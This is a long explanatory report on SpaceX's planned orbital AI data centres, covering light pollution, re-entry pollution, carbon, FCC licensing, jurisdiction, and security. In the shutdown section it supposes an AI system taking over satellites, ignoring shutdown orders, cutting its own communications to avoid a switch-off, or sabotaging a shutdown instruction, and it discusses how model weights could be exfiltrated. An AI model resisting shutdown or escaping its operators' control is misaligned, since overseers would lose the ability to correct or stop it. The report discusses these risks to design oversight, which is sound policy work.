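Marcy's stations resemble Starcloud's long-term design, and his brightness figures do not apply to the much smaller satellites that SpaceX and Google plan. A station 4 km wide moving at 7.6 km a second would hide a star for about half a second, not the several seconds he gives.

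Boley and colleagues model each satellite as a matt sphere with an area of 800 square metres that reflects a fifth of the sunlight. With SpaceX's full constellation in orbit, an observer at 30° latitude at 6 p.m. in winter would have about 79,000 satellites brighter than magnitude 5 in view, compared with about 470 stars. Near the poles, the rings of satellites would stay in view all through the winter night.

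Dimming could make the satellites much harder to see. Shane Ross, an engineer at Virginia Tech, redrew the rings with the brightness of real Starlinks, which SpaceX has made darker, and they became faint points barely visible in the evening, Scientific American reports. But bigger satellites reflect more light. With the same dimming, a satellite of 800 square metres would be about two magnitudes brighter than a Starlink of 105, or roughly magnitude 4 to 5 before allowing for its higher orbit. SpaceX would have to dim its data centres more than it has dimmed Starlink to keep them invisible to the naked eye.

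Telescopes are far more sensitive than eyes. Jangid and colleagues simulated a year of observations at the Rubin Observatory in Chile, which repeatedly photographs the southern sky with a very wide camera. On average, about 20% of its exposures would contain at least one sunlit satellite, and on some nights 80% would. Near twilight on moonless nights, the satellites would make the sky itself more than ten times as bright. The simulated satellites are probably too bright, because their 400-kilowatt solar arrays have about twice the area SpaceX first gave. Smaller arrays would make the streaks fainter but would not reduce the number of satellites crossing the camera's view. Even a tenth of the constellation would leave streaks throughout the year.

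Darker surfaces do not help infrared astronomy. A Starmind satellite would emit 175 kilowatts of infrared radiation, and it would keep glowing in the Earth's shadow while its chips ran. Van Berkel calls a glow of even 100 kilowatts "a major headache for infrared astronomy". Satellites' electronics also leak radio waves, which the LOFAR radio telescope has recorded from Starlinks.

### Burning satellites and rocket soot

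A satellite at the end of its life usually re-enters the atmosphere and burns. If a million satellites each lasted five years, one would come down about every three minutes. At four tonnes each, that would be 800,000 tonnes a year. SpaceX brought down 260 Starlinks in the six months to May 2026, according to TechSpot, a rate of at most about 300 tonnes a year.

Aluminium in burning satellites turns into fine particles of aluminium oxide, which can stay in the stratosphere. Researchers suspect the particles could damage the ozone layer and alter temperatures and winds high in the atmosphere. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration has simulated 10,000 tonnes of re-entering satellites a year, one-eightieth of what the full Starmind could produce. Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts in orbit would produce 30 to 70 times as much aluminium oxide as the constellations already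 planned. Nobody knows how harmful this would be. The European Space Agency plans to measure a re-entry from the inside in 2027, using sensors on a spacecraft called Draco as it breaks up.

Some pieces of satellites also reach the ground. In 2024, a 2.5-kilogram fragment of a Starlink satellite landed on a farm in Saskatchewan. It is the only Starlink fragment SpaceX knows to have reached the ground.

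Rockets emit soot, which warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight. Starship burns methane, which makes less soot than the fuels of most earlier rockets, and Forethought considers the effect negligible at today's launch rates. But keeping 175 gigawatts in orbit with four-tonne satellites would take about 5,300 Starship flights a year, more than 16 times the number of launches attempted worldwide in 2025. Forethought thinks soot could matter at that scale.

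### Carbon

Forethought finds that building and replacing an orbital data centre emits 20 to 45 times less carbon than running one on the ground with gas power. Compared with a ground site that uses solar panels and some gas, the orbital data centre emits two to five times less. A ground site that runs entirely on renewable power emits less carbon than the orbital one.

A rough calculation supports these ranges. Each Starship flight burns about 980 tonnes of methane, which produces about 2,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Launching a gigawatt of satellites weighing 23 to 41 kilograms per kilowatt takes 152 to 274 flights. Spread over a five-year life, the launches emit 80,000 to 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A gigawatt of gas power emits about 3.5 million tonnes a year, 24 to 43 times as much. If the gas turbines run only a tenth of the time, as in Forethought's solar and gas plant,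 the ratio falls to between two and four. The calculation leaves out emissions from building the satellites and producing the fuel, so orbit's advantage would be smaller.

Companies that cannot wait for a grid connection are mostly turning to gas, so gas is the more realistic comparison for now. The advantage shrinks as they add solar panels and batteries.

### Lower orbits, steering and graveyards

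SpaceX replied to its critics in March 2026 that it would coordinate with NASA to protect crewed spacecraft, science missions and launch windows. The company relies mainly on steering satellites out of the way. Shi and Christensen agree that it operates Starlink to a high standard, but add that most of its rivals have little or no experience operating satellites.

Flying lower is the most effective protection against long-lived debris. SpaceX is moving about 4,400 Starlinks from 550 km down to 480 km for this reason, AllMind AI reports. The FCC has accepted Starmind's debris plan only below 600 km and wants a new filing before SpaceX flies higher, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). But lower dawn-dusk orbits spend more time in shadow, and putting the whole constellation between 500 and 600 km would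 make it about five times as dense.

Head Topics reports in *FCC Approves SpaceX OneWeb 1M Satellite Constellation With Waiver Delay* that SpaceX asked for permission to move satellites above 600 km into disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun instead of burning them up, and that the regulator put off the decision. A graveyard orbit around the Earth would keep aluminium out of the stratosphere, but it would collect up to 200,000 dead satellites a year at heights where debris hardly ever falls. An orbit around the Sun avoids both problems but takes much more propellant. A satellite with efficient electric thrusters like Starlink's would need about a quarter of its launch mass as propellant to escape the Earth, or roughly one tonne for a four-tonne satellite.

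Recycling satellites in orbit would avoid both the pollution and the graveyard. SpaceX mentions this in its application, but Shi and Christensen note that the company has yet to give details.

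## Which law applies to a computer in orbit

A satellite in low orbit flies over dozens of countries a day, but none of them gains legal power over it as a result. States control the air above their territory but not the space beyond it, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, forbids them to claim any part of space. The treaty ties each satellite to particular states on the ground. A computer in orbit is therefore under one country's law, as a ship on the high seas is under the law of the country whose flag it flies.

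### The states behind a satellite

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space, as well as for what its own space agency does. The state must authorise those companies and keep supervising them. Under Article VIII, the state that enters an object in its register keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it in space. The United States can therefore apply its laws to a satellite on the American register, while France has no such power over that satellite, even when it is above Paris.

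A state is a "launching state" if it launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or launch pad. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, launching states must pay for damage the object causes on the ground even if they were not at fault, but they must pay for damage in space only if they were at fault. The 1975 Registration Convention requires a launching state to register the object. If there are several launching states, they agree on which one will register it.

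If a company in Luxembourg buys a Starship flight from Texas, the United States is a launching state because the rocket leaves from its territory. Luxembourg can claim to be one too because its company bought the launch, although lawyers disagree about whether a private purchase counts. If Luxembourg registers the satellite, it has jurisdiction over it, but the United States still has to pay if a falling piece damages someone's house. Starmind's case is simpler because the company, the rocket and the launch sites are all American.

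Jurisdiction allows a state to apply its laws in orbit, but they do not apply there automatically. Legislators wrote most laws for activities on the ground. Congress passed a separate act in 1990 to extend American patent law to inventions made or used on American spacecraft. Where Congress has not extended a law to space, an agency can argue that the law does not apply outside the country, as one did in the Starmind case.

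Local governments lose the most control when a data centre moves to orbit. On the ground, it may need zoning approval, an air permit for its generators and a supply of water, and the bodies that grant these can refuse or set conditions. A satellite needs none of them, as New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* points out. Host countries also lose their powers over the site. For example, the European Union requires data centres of 500 kilowatts or more on its territory to report their energy and water use, but this rule would not apply to a satellite.

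### What the Starmind order licenses

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, decided the first American case on 25 November 2026, in order DA 26-1273. The licence is narrower than headlines about a million data centres suggested. SpaceX's Starmind satellites will exchange data by laser, which the FCC does not license. Báo Mới's *Mỹ cấp phép SpaceX Starmind triển khai một triệu trung tâm* (2026) reports that the licence covers radio links for tracking and commanding the satellites when the lasers fail. Without these backup links, the FCC would have had almost nothing to license.

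SpaceX's satellites may transmit on 18.8 to 19.3 gigahertz and receive on 28.6 to 29.1 gigahertz. SpaceX had asked for a wider transmission band, starting at 18.3 gigahertz, and for altitudes up to 2,000 km, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). It received approval for altitudes of 500 to 1,002 km. It may not claim protection from other operators' signals, and it must stop transmitting at once if someone reports interference and provides evidence. It also needs a separate licence before any ground station may communicate with the satellites.

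SpaceX has to meet four deadlines, and TechRadar reports that missing one could invalidate the authorisation. The table also shows the compute each stage would supply and the number of full Starship flights needed after the previous deadline, assuming 175 kilowatts and four tonnes per satellite. It leaves out replacements for worn-out satellites.

| Deadline | Satellites in service | Compute | Full Starship flights |
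|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | 175 kilowatts | 1 |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 17.5 gigawatts | 2,700 |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 87.5 gigawatts | 10,700 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 175 gigawatts | 13,300 |

The last two years would require about 6,700 flights a year, but we can't infer SpaceX's plans from the dates, because they follow a standard formula. The FCC rewrote its satellite rules in July 2026, and the National Law Review's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)* (2026) explains that the new schedule copies the one used by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. An operator has seven years to start. After that, it must reach a tenth of its constellation within two years, half within five and all of it within seven.

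The old, much stricter rules required an operator to deploy half its satellites within six years or lose its bond. SpaceX first asked for an exemption from every deadline, then switched to the new schedule in October, Báo Mới reports. The new rules also drop the bond for systems like Starmind that apply outside a processing round, in which the FCC considers rival applications for the same frequencies together. SpaceX can therefore hold a licence without risking a bond, even if it never builds the satellites.

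### The 600-kilometre line

American rules require a satellite that ends its mission below 2,000 km to re-enter the atmosphere within five years. SpaceX asked to use disposal orbits instead for its higher satellites. The FCC deferred that request because it thought SpaceX's evidence was too thin, and SpaceX can submit more. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) quotes the order's label as "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part", although РБК-Україна's *SpaceX хоче вивести на орбіту мільйон супутників Starmind* reports that the FCC rejected the request.

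Until it does, it may not launch any Starmind satellite above 600 km, according to Báo Mới and IBTimes UK. The FCC made a similar decision in January 2026, when it approved thousands of new Starlink satellites but deferred 14,988 that would fly above 600 km (SatNews, 2026).

This condition covers nearly the whole project. Four of the six altitude bands are above the line, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). The Russian site ixbt.com reports that SpaceX plans 998,240 satellites in four bands between 686 and 1,002 km. If that is right, the debris plan that the FCC has accepted covers only about 1,760 of the million satellites, enough for about 0.3 gigawatts. Those satellites would let SpaceX meet the 2033 deadline but not the 2035 one, so the FCC has yet to make its more important decision.

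### The objections and the answers

About 1,500 people and organisations commented on the application, and Amazon, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to refuse it. Amazon called it "an exercise in publicity and messaging" and calculated that launching a million satellites would take more than 220 years, according to Crisolago in *Amazon tried to kill Musk’s plan for 1 million AI satellites*. That implies about 4,500 satellites a year, more than SpaceX launched in 2025. The estimate is fair at today's launch rates, but SpaceX is counting on Starship to increase them.

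Amazon's better argument was that every other operator in low orbit would have to plan around a constellation that might never exist. The FCC responded with conditions on frequencies. SpaceX gets no priority in using them, must protect operators from earlier rounds, and must coordinate with everyone else in the band. These conditions don't help a rival choose an altitude. On crowding, the FCC replied that its rules set no limit on how many satellites may share similar orbits, and that it would not create one in a single licensing case. Agencies do normally set such limits through general rules, but the FCC has now licensed a million satellites even though no one in the American government has decided how many are too many.

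The Secure World Foundation and DarkSky International, which campaigns against light pollution, objected to the waivers. They argued that dropping the processing round, the bond and the old deadlines together removed every safeguard against an untested technology. The FCC answered that it had often waived these rules for untested technology, naming companies such as Reflect Orbital and Muon Space, and that nothing limits the number of waivers in one application. These precedents are a poor match for a million satellites. Crisolago notes that the FCC had approved one test satellite for Reflect Orbital.

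The FCC considered SpaceX's voluntary commitment to coordinate with the National Science Foundation sufficient for optical astronomy, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026). The American Astronomical Society complained that the licence does not formally require this coordination. The FCC dismissed the society's concern about waste heat and infrared telescopes, and declined to consider whether the satellites could cool themselves or make money, because none of these issues concerns radio.

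The environmental objection is the one most likely to end up in court. The National Environmental Policy Act normally requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions. The FCC takes the view that the act does not apply to activity in space, because it happens outside American territory, and that launches are the Federal Aviation Administration's responsibility. It had adopted this view as general policy in October. *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (Conley, 2026) quotes the reply of Jan Hasselman, of the legal group Earthjustice, that the law requires the FCC "to consider all the risks and impacts".

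Earthjustice has a precedent. In 1993 a federal appeals court held, in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Massey*, that the act covered an American waste incinerator in Antarctica. Like orbit, Antarctica belongs to no country, and officials had made the decision in the United States. The soot and metal particles would also spread through the atmosphere above America, whatever the legal status of the orbit. But Congress has never said that the act extends to space, although it has extended patent law there. FCC staff issued the order on the commissioners' behalf, so opponents have to ask the commissioners to review it before they can sue.

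### Which AI rules still apply

The order does not address AI, and the FCC has no power over what the chips compute. But most AI rules depend on who sells a model and who uses it, and those sellers and users are still on Earth.

The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a law whose reach doesn't depend on where the computer is. It covers anyone who puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the provider is based, and foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. A chatbot that answers a customer in Berlin is covered whether it runs on a Starmind satellite or in Virginia. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, wherever the chips were. It would not cover a model that an American company used only for itself in America, whether the company trained it in orbit or in Texas.

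Rules aimed at companies apply just as easily to computing in orbit. For instance, California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers developers based on how much computation they use in training.

Rules that define a data centre as a place are easier to avoid. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, made companies report any cluster above 10²⁰ operations a second, along with its location. At Nvidia's stated speed for Kyber Galaxy, 28 Starmind satellites would pass that threshold. But the order counted only machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and joined by links of more than 100 gigabits a second. A company could have argued that satellites flying 100 metres apart are not in one data centre. Lawmakers can fix this by defining clusters by their capacity and connections, if they do so before the satellites launch.

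### Personal data

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, covers companies established in the EU wherever they process data, and foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU. These companies are still covered if they move their servers to orbit.

The GDPR's rules on sending data abroad are harder to apply to a satellite, because they deal with transfers to a "third country" and orbit is not a country. European regulators look at who receives the data. If a German hospital sends records to a satellite run by SpaceX, the recipient is an American company, so the hospital would need the same legal basis as for a transfer to the United States. If the hospital ran its own satellite, there would be no separate recipient, and arguably no transfer.

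Some countries require certain data to be stored within their borders. India's central bank, for example, requires companies to store payment data in India. An orbital data centre cannot meet such a rule, so it cannot store this data for customers unless governments change the law.

American investigators would have less trouble. In 2013 they served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin, which the company fought up to the Supreme Court. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, under which American providers must hand over data they control whether it is inside or outside the country, which would include a satellite. Foreign police would have to ask the company or the American government for the data.

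### Chips

American export rules do not count a launch into space as an export, so SpaceX can launch Nvidia's best chips from Texas without an export licence, even though the satellite will pass over China several times a day. The rules still cover American chips in orbit, and giving a Chinese company control of such a satellite would require permission. A company launching from another country would first have to export the chips there.

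Export controls left a gap for rented computing, because they mainly covered who received a chip and much less who used it remotely. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that supplying computing to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction could need a licence, but ordinary commercial rental was mostly outside the rules. A Chinese firm renting time on a satellite raises the same problem as one renting time in Malaysia. In orbit, the operator may also be the only party who can tell which customer is using which chip.

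### Could companies shop for a lenient flag?

Many shipowners register their ships in countries where they don't live, and Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register a large share of the world's shipping. Something similar has happened with the radio frequencies and orbital positions that satellites use. Around 1990 Tonga applied to the ITU for 16 positions in geostationary orbit and rented out some of those it obtained. In 2021 Rwanda filed plans for about 327,000 satellites linked to a startup run by Greg Wyler, the founder of the satellite internet company OneWeb.

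Registering the satellites themselves with a lenient state is harder, because the registering state has to be a launching state. Launch is an even bigger obstacle, because for years the only rocket cheap enough for orbital computing will probably be Starship, which flies from American soil. The Federal Aviation Administration can review a foreign customer's payload and refuse it on grounds of safety, national security or foreign policy. The United States also has a reason to review these payloads, because it remains liable for damage wherever the satellites are registered.

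An American company gains little legal freedom by launching from another country. In 2017 the FCC refused the startup Swarm Technologies permission for four tiny satellites because it feared that nobody could track them. Swarm, whose offices and customers were in America, launched them from India anyway in January 2018, and the FCC made it pay $900,000.

Ground stations also give governments some control. Foreign satellite operators need the FCC's permission to exchange radio signals with stations in the United States, and the FCC also asks them about debris. This gives governments more control over satellite internet, which needs an antenna at each customer's home, than over orbital computing. An orbital data centre could send its answers to a station in a permissive country and on through ordinary cables. To stop the service, a government would then have to act against the company or its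 customers, as it would with any foreign website.

A company with foreign chips, a foreign rocket and no business in America or Europe could avoid nearly all of these rules. At present, most companies that fit this description are Chinese and subject to Chinese law.

SpaceX has had little need to look for a more lenient regulator abroad, because the FCC gave it a licence with no bond, no environmental review and no limit on crowding. In a statement published with the July rules, the FCC said it aimed to make the United States "the best place to launch, operate, and license". Other governments that want the industry may feel pressure to match those terms, and a company could then get lenient rules without changing the country that licenses it.

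## Switching off, stealing from and attacking computers in orbit

American law applies to Starmind satellites, but officials cannot reach them in person. Their distance makes it harder for a government to shut down the computers and for a thief to copy the models on them, but it gives little protection against missiles.

### Stopping the chips

If a company refuses to shut down a data centre on the ground, a government can send in officers or cut the power. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued in 2026 that a government could stop a data centre in orbit only by legally ordering the company to shut it down or by destroying the satellites. The order would fail if a company that thought it was close to superintelligence defied the government, or if an AI system took over the satellites and ignored everyone. The government might then do nothing about a serious danger, or destroy an expensive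 constellation over a minor one.

Leicht therefore wants governments to require a remote shutdown system before companies launch enough AI computing to be dangerous. The strictest version would be a dead man's switch, which turns the chips off unless they keep receiving a signal to continue. An AI system could not avoid shutdown by cutting its own communications.

Switching off a computer in orbit looks fairly easy to engineer. Forethought reports that SpaceX has changed Starlink's software in service to get around jamming, although the law firm Jones Walker writes that satellites cannot easily be updated or overridden after launch. An operator could also cut off the chips' power by turning the solar panels away from the Sun, because a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit needs only enough battery for about 20 minutes of darkness. The switch would have to be in a separate circuit that the AI chips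 cannot reprogram.

The Radio Regulations, a treaty, already require a switch of this kind for radio. According to ITU's *Space services*, satellites must carry devices for "immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand". In 2003 the ITU warned that some designers might be leaving them out. American rules in force in early 2026 also accepted a timer or a limited battery life, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cessation of emissions*, and so set a modest precedent for a dead man's switch. But these rules cover transmitters, not computers. Starmind uses radio only as a backup for its lasers, according to Voice&Data's *SpaceX gets US clearance for 1 mn orbital data centre satellites* (2026), so an order to stop radio transmissions would leave its chips and lasers running.

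Leicht thinks ground stations give governments little leverage, because a company that loses one can switch to another while the AI agents on the satellites keep running. China already has stations in several places and has agreed with other countries to set up 18 for tracking and commanding satellites, according to *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a study from NSDPI, a national-security institute at the University of Virginia.

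Starmind would be easier to cut off, since its satellites reach users through Starlink. If Starlink refused their laser connections, they would lose their link to customers and stop receiving fresh tracking data for avoiding collisions. This could isolate an AI system that had taken over the satellites, but it would not help against SpaceX, which owns both constellations. A government could also refuse further launches, but the satellites already in orbit would take about five years to wear out.

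JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) goes further than Leicht and calls orbital infrastructure "immune" to the kill switches of sovereign states. This claim is wrong for the United States as long as SpaceX obeys the law, because American courts can reach its staff, money and rockets. The claim is much closer to the truth for other countries. India, for example, could block a service at home but could not force the satellites to shut down.

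### Who should hold the switch?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to shut down an AI system and cut off its users if the system took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earns them at least $500 million a year. Two members of Congress introduced the bill in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident that it called "unprecedented", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

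After a serious incident, such as an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but a request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying the order could cost the company $20 million a day.

The bill never mentions satellites, but it applies to companies wherever their chips are. Its main weakness is that the company operates the switch, so a company that decided to disobey could refuse to use it. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, so it might not apply to a laboratory running an unreleased model for its own research.

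Giving the government direct control would close the first gap but create a different danger. Leicht warns that detailed remote oversight would concentrate power, and he does not want it in the hands of "an unconstrained executive". In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. Anthropic had to carry out that order, whereas a government with its own switch could act without the company and leave any dispute until afterwards.

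Lawmakers could require codes from two bodies, for example a security agency and a court, though this would slow the response. A dead man's switch turns the chips off when a signal stops arriving, so anyone who can block or withhold the signal can shut down the whole fleet. Without one, the chips stay on until they are ordered off, and an AI system that controls the satellite's communications can ignore the order.

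The government could impose such a requirement on launches from American soil when the Federal Aviation Administration reviews the payload.

### Checking a limit on computing

If countries agreed to cap their AI computing, inspectors would have to check the chips in orbit too. The law firm Jones Walker argues, in the National Law Review's version of its article, that AI rules assume auditors can inspect a system, but that auditors of a system in orbit would have to rely on remote analysis and the operator's word.

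That is a good objection to rules about what the chips compute, but chips are probably easier to count in orbit than on the ground, where a company can put them in an ordinary warehouse. Under its 2026 rules, the FCC requires an applicant to declare how many satellites it will fly and in which orbits, and to certify that each will send a unique identifying signal. Other countries can check the number of satellites and their orbits with their own radars and telescopes. The area of a satellite's solar panels also limits how much power its chips can draw.

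A satellite's heat shows whether its chips are running. According to the heat balance in the cooling section, a Starmind radiator runs at about 30 °C when it sheds 175 kilowatts. With no waste heat to shed, it would cool to about −90 °C and give off a seventh as much infrared light. An operator could use heaters to make an idle satellite look busy, but could hardly hide the heat from one that is running.

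Inspectors could therefore verify a limit in watts from a distance. A limit on calculations would be harder to verify, because newer chips do several times as much work per watt. Inspectors would have to see the chips before launch, but one visit might be enough, since nobody could replace the chips later without sending up a repair craft. The difficulty is political, because the United States would have to let foreign inspectors into factories and launch sites where rocket technology is a military secret.

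Telescopes can't show whether a satellite is training a model or answering questions. Satellites flying a few hundred metres apart would suggest training, but some ways of dividing inference among satellites need the same spacing. Leicht hopes for chips with built-in features that report or restrict how they are used, and he thinks a treaty between the United States and China would need such chips anyway.

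### Stealing a model

Anyone who copies a model's weights, or parameters, has the model. Forethought argues that weights are safer in orbit. The research organisation RAND has listed ways of stealing weights, and theft by insiders or by people with physical access to the machines is among the hardest to prevent. A satellite has no staff, maintenance visits or USB ports. Forethought thinks that companies could also leave out docking ports and removable storage, so that even a spacecraft alongside could not extract the data.

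The gain could be large, because no data centre on Earth meets RAND's highest security level, which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. A task force on that level estimates that reaching it will take at least five years and substantial government support.

The protection applies only to the satellite in orbit. A spy could tamper with it in the factory, and engineers control it from stations on the ground. Forethought cites the 2022 attack on the satellite internet company Viasat. Without touching the satellite, the attackers broke into the network on the ground and sent destructive commands that disabled thousands of customers' modems across Europe. A remote shutdown system would create a similar target, since whoever stole its codes could turn off the constellation.

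Forethought suggests launching satellites without model weights, uploading the weights over an encrypted link and never sending them back down. This deals with tampering before launch only if the hardware has not been compromised. Companies will probably keep training their largest models on the ground, so the original weights would stay there and orbit would mainly protect the copies used for inference.

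A hacker who took over a satellite's software could also send the model's weights to the ground. At 20 gigabits a second, about what one Starlink satellite can send down, a two-terabyte model would take 13 minutes. If hardware limited each Starmind satellite to the 12 megabits a second that its text output needs, the theft would take about 15 days, so the operator might notice it.

NSDPI points out that a constellation's operator can split sensitive data across satellites so that a single breach reveals only part of it. This works for stored files but conflicts with the most practical plan for inference, in which one satellite holds a whole model.

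### Ways to attack a satellite

No single strike can destroy a constellation of many small satellites, which NSDPI counts as an advantage over one large station. Forethought estimates that an anti-satellite missile costs tens of millions of dollars and a replacement satellite a few million. Even at $10 million a missile, shooting down the 5,700 satellites in a one-gigawatt constellation one by one would cost $57 billion, more than the $35 billion that the whole constellation costs in Forethought's middle scenario.

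Flying in close formation weakens this defence. Under NASA's standard break-up model, a four-tonne satellite would shatter into roughly 130,000 pieces of a centimetre or more. If they spread evenly, over a hundred would hit each neighbour 150 metres away. One missile could destroy a cluster of ten Starmind satellites carrying some $45 million of computing equipment, though a missile that only tore through a thin solar panel would do much less damage.

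| Weapon | Cost | Debris | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile from the ground | Tens of millions of dollars each | Thousands of fragments | One satellite, or a close cluster |
| Microwave weapon | No public estimate | None at first | One satellite at a time |
| Satellite that approaches its target | One spacecraft, reusable in principle | None if it only disables the target | One satellite at a time |
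| Nuclear blast | One warhead and rocket | None at first | A whole band of altitudes, including the attacker's own satellites |
| Jamming | Low | None | Users in one region |

Microwave weapons can burn out a satellite's electronics without breaking it apart. American military intelligence judges that China is working on them, according to Forethought. But a disabled satellite can no longer steer, so in a crowded orbit it may cause a collision later.

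China, Russia and the United States are all developing spacecraft that can approach other satellites. China's Shijian-21 has docked with a satellite and moved it to another orbit. NSDPI says the United States lacks this ability, but a Northrop Grumman spacecraft docked with a commercial satellite in 2020. Forethought thinks defenders have the advantage, because an attacker has to manoeuvre for every target while the defender launches replacements in batches. In a ring with satellites 4 km apart, though, an attacker could drift from one to the next with speed changes of a few centimetres a second. At one target a day, it would still need almost 16 years to disable a gigawatt of computing.

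A nuclear explosion in space could leave a belt of radiation that slowly ruins any country's satellites. An American test in 1962 damaged several satellites, including Britain's first. Forethought expects that such an attack would bring forceful retaliation, so it would appeal only to a state with little to lose in orbit.

Jamming interrupts the service but doesn't damage the computers. SpaceX largely overcame Russian jamming of Starlink in Ukraine in 2022 by changing how its signals hop between frequencies. In 2026 Iranian jamming caused the loss of more than 80% of data packets. Forethought reports that SpaceX cut the loss to around 10% in some areas but did not fully restore service. An orbital data centre could avoid jamming by using a ground station outside the jammed region.

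### Does vulnerability keep the peace?

Leicht thinks it is useful that satellites are easy to hit. He worries that a country seeking a decisive advantage will let AI systems improve themselves without adequate control. If rival countries can destroy each other's computers, each may hold back from such a project and may deter the others from starting one. This resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a doctrine published in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which states threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. Satellites suit it because nobody can hide them or put them in a bunker.

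He concedes that the balance could fail if one country launched satellites faster than others built weapons, or if rivals held back for fear of debris. He therefore wants more countries to build ground-based anti-satellite weapons if orbital computing succeeds. He expects "mutually assured Kessler syndrome" to deter well because the country with the most satellites has the most to lose.

Destroying a constellation is harder than destroying one satellite. Weapons that spare other satellites are too slow or expensive to stop many gigawatts of orbital computing, and those that could do it quickly would also wreck orbits that everyone uses. Debris is also a poor way to stop a project in an emergency, because a chain of collisions can take years to develop. A reckless project could also run in data centres on the ground, where most computing will probably remain well into the 2030s.

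A government would also have to know that the project was under way. It could see that the satellites were busy but easily mistake ordinary work for a dangerous training run. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that a state might interpret an attack on an orbital data centre as part of a wider campaign against its space systems. The risk is especially high for Starmind because armed forces use the Starlink network that carries its traffic. The institute wants governments to settle the wartime legal status of such satellites before companies deploy them.

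Vulnerability may encourage an early attack. A rival that expects a constellation to become too large to destroy has a reason to strike while it is small, and the owner has a reason to build weapons to defend it. Treaties have so far done little to restrain either. The United States stopped destructive missile tests against satellites in 2022, but Forethought describes talks on these weapons as mostly gridlocked.

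Leicht admits that the weapons are imprecise and likely to escalate a conflict, and that building them at scale might make satellites so hard to insure that companies give up on orbital computing. Some governments might welcome that. Countries without their own rockets could lose influence if AI moved to orbit, so they would have little reason to keep the satellites safe.

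## Who would hold power over AI infrastructure

If SpaceX makes launches cheap years before anyone else does, it will own the only affordable way to put data centres in orbit. Forethought worries that this would concentrate power.

1. Orbital computing pays only if launch is very cheap.
2. For several years, only SpaceX will be able to launch that cheaply.
3. SpaceX also develops AI and sells computing to other AI developers.
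4. Those developers will need orbit in order to keep growing.

If all four hold, SpaceX can decide which of its rivals grow and what they pay. The evidence for the first three is good, but the fourth is doubtful.

### The lead in launch

SpaceX itself accepts that AI computing in space depends on cheap launch. According to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, AI satellites at scale "need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling". SpaceX also has a clear lead in launch. ChainCatcher quotes its claim to have launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit every year since 2023. In 2025 it launched 2,213 tonnes on 170 flights, about a tenth of what one gigawatt of Starmind satellites may weigh.

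Blue Origin announced on 19 November 2026 that its New Glenn rocket would launch several Google computing satellites in early 2029, each with about as much computing as one rack on the ground, according to CNA's *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029*. New Glenn has not flown since an explosion in May, and Blue Origin has promised to fly it again before the end of 2026 (Mediasat's *Google signs deal with Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites* (2026)). If Google's satellites weighed as much as Starmind's, one New Glenn could carry about 11 of them, or two megawatts. The deal shows that Google can avoid SpaceX for an experiment, but not that it could do so for a gigawatt, because New Glenn throws away its upper stage on every flight.

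Customers already have trouble getting onto SpaceX's existing rocket, Falcon 9. According to a Reuters analysis summarised in Moise (2026), *SpaceX schimbă regulile în industria spațială*, SpaceX's own Starlink missions grew from 54% of Falcon 9 launches in 2020 to 79% in 2026. At least seven companies have learned that the rocket is fully booked for two or three years. The price of a launch rose from about $54 million in 2013 to $74 million, roughly in line with inflation, so SpaceX has mostly rationed flights by turning customers away rather than charging more. Canales (2026), in *Every Constellation Is Now a Starship Derivative*, argues that launch capacity now limits every satellite constellation more than money or radio frequencies do.

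SpaceX warns in its prospectus that it may put its own payloads ahead of those of government and commercial customers to reach its "orbital compute goals", and that those customers might sue. So far, it has treated competitors better than this warning suggests. It launched satellites for OneWeb, a competitor of Starlink, after Russia refused to in 2022, and it has launched Amazon's internet satellites. But those were small orders, whereas a rival's gigawatt constellation would compete with Starmind for hundreds of Starship flights.

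### Selling computing to rivals

SpaceX acquired xAI, the Musk company that develops the Grok AI models, on 2 February 2026. It also rents computing to Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors, for $1.25 billion a month, Semafor reports. The contract covers SpaceX's Colossus data centre in Memphis and runs until May 2029, but either company can end it with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceWar.

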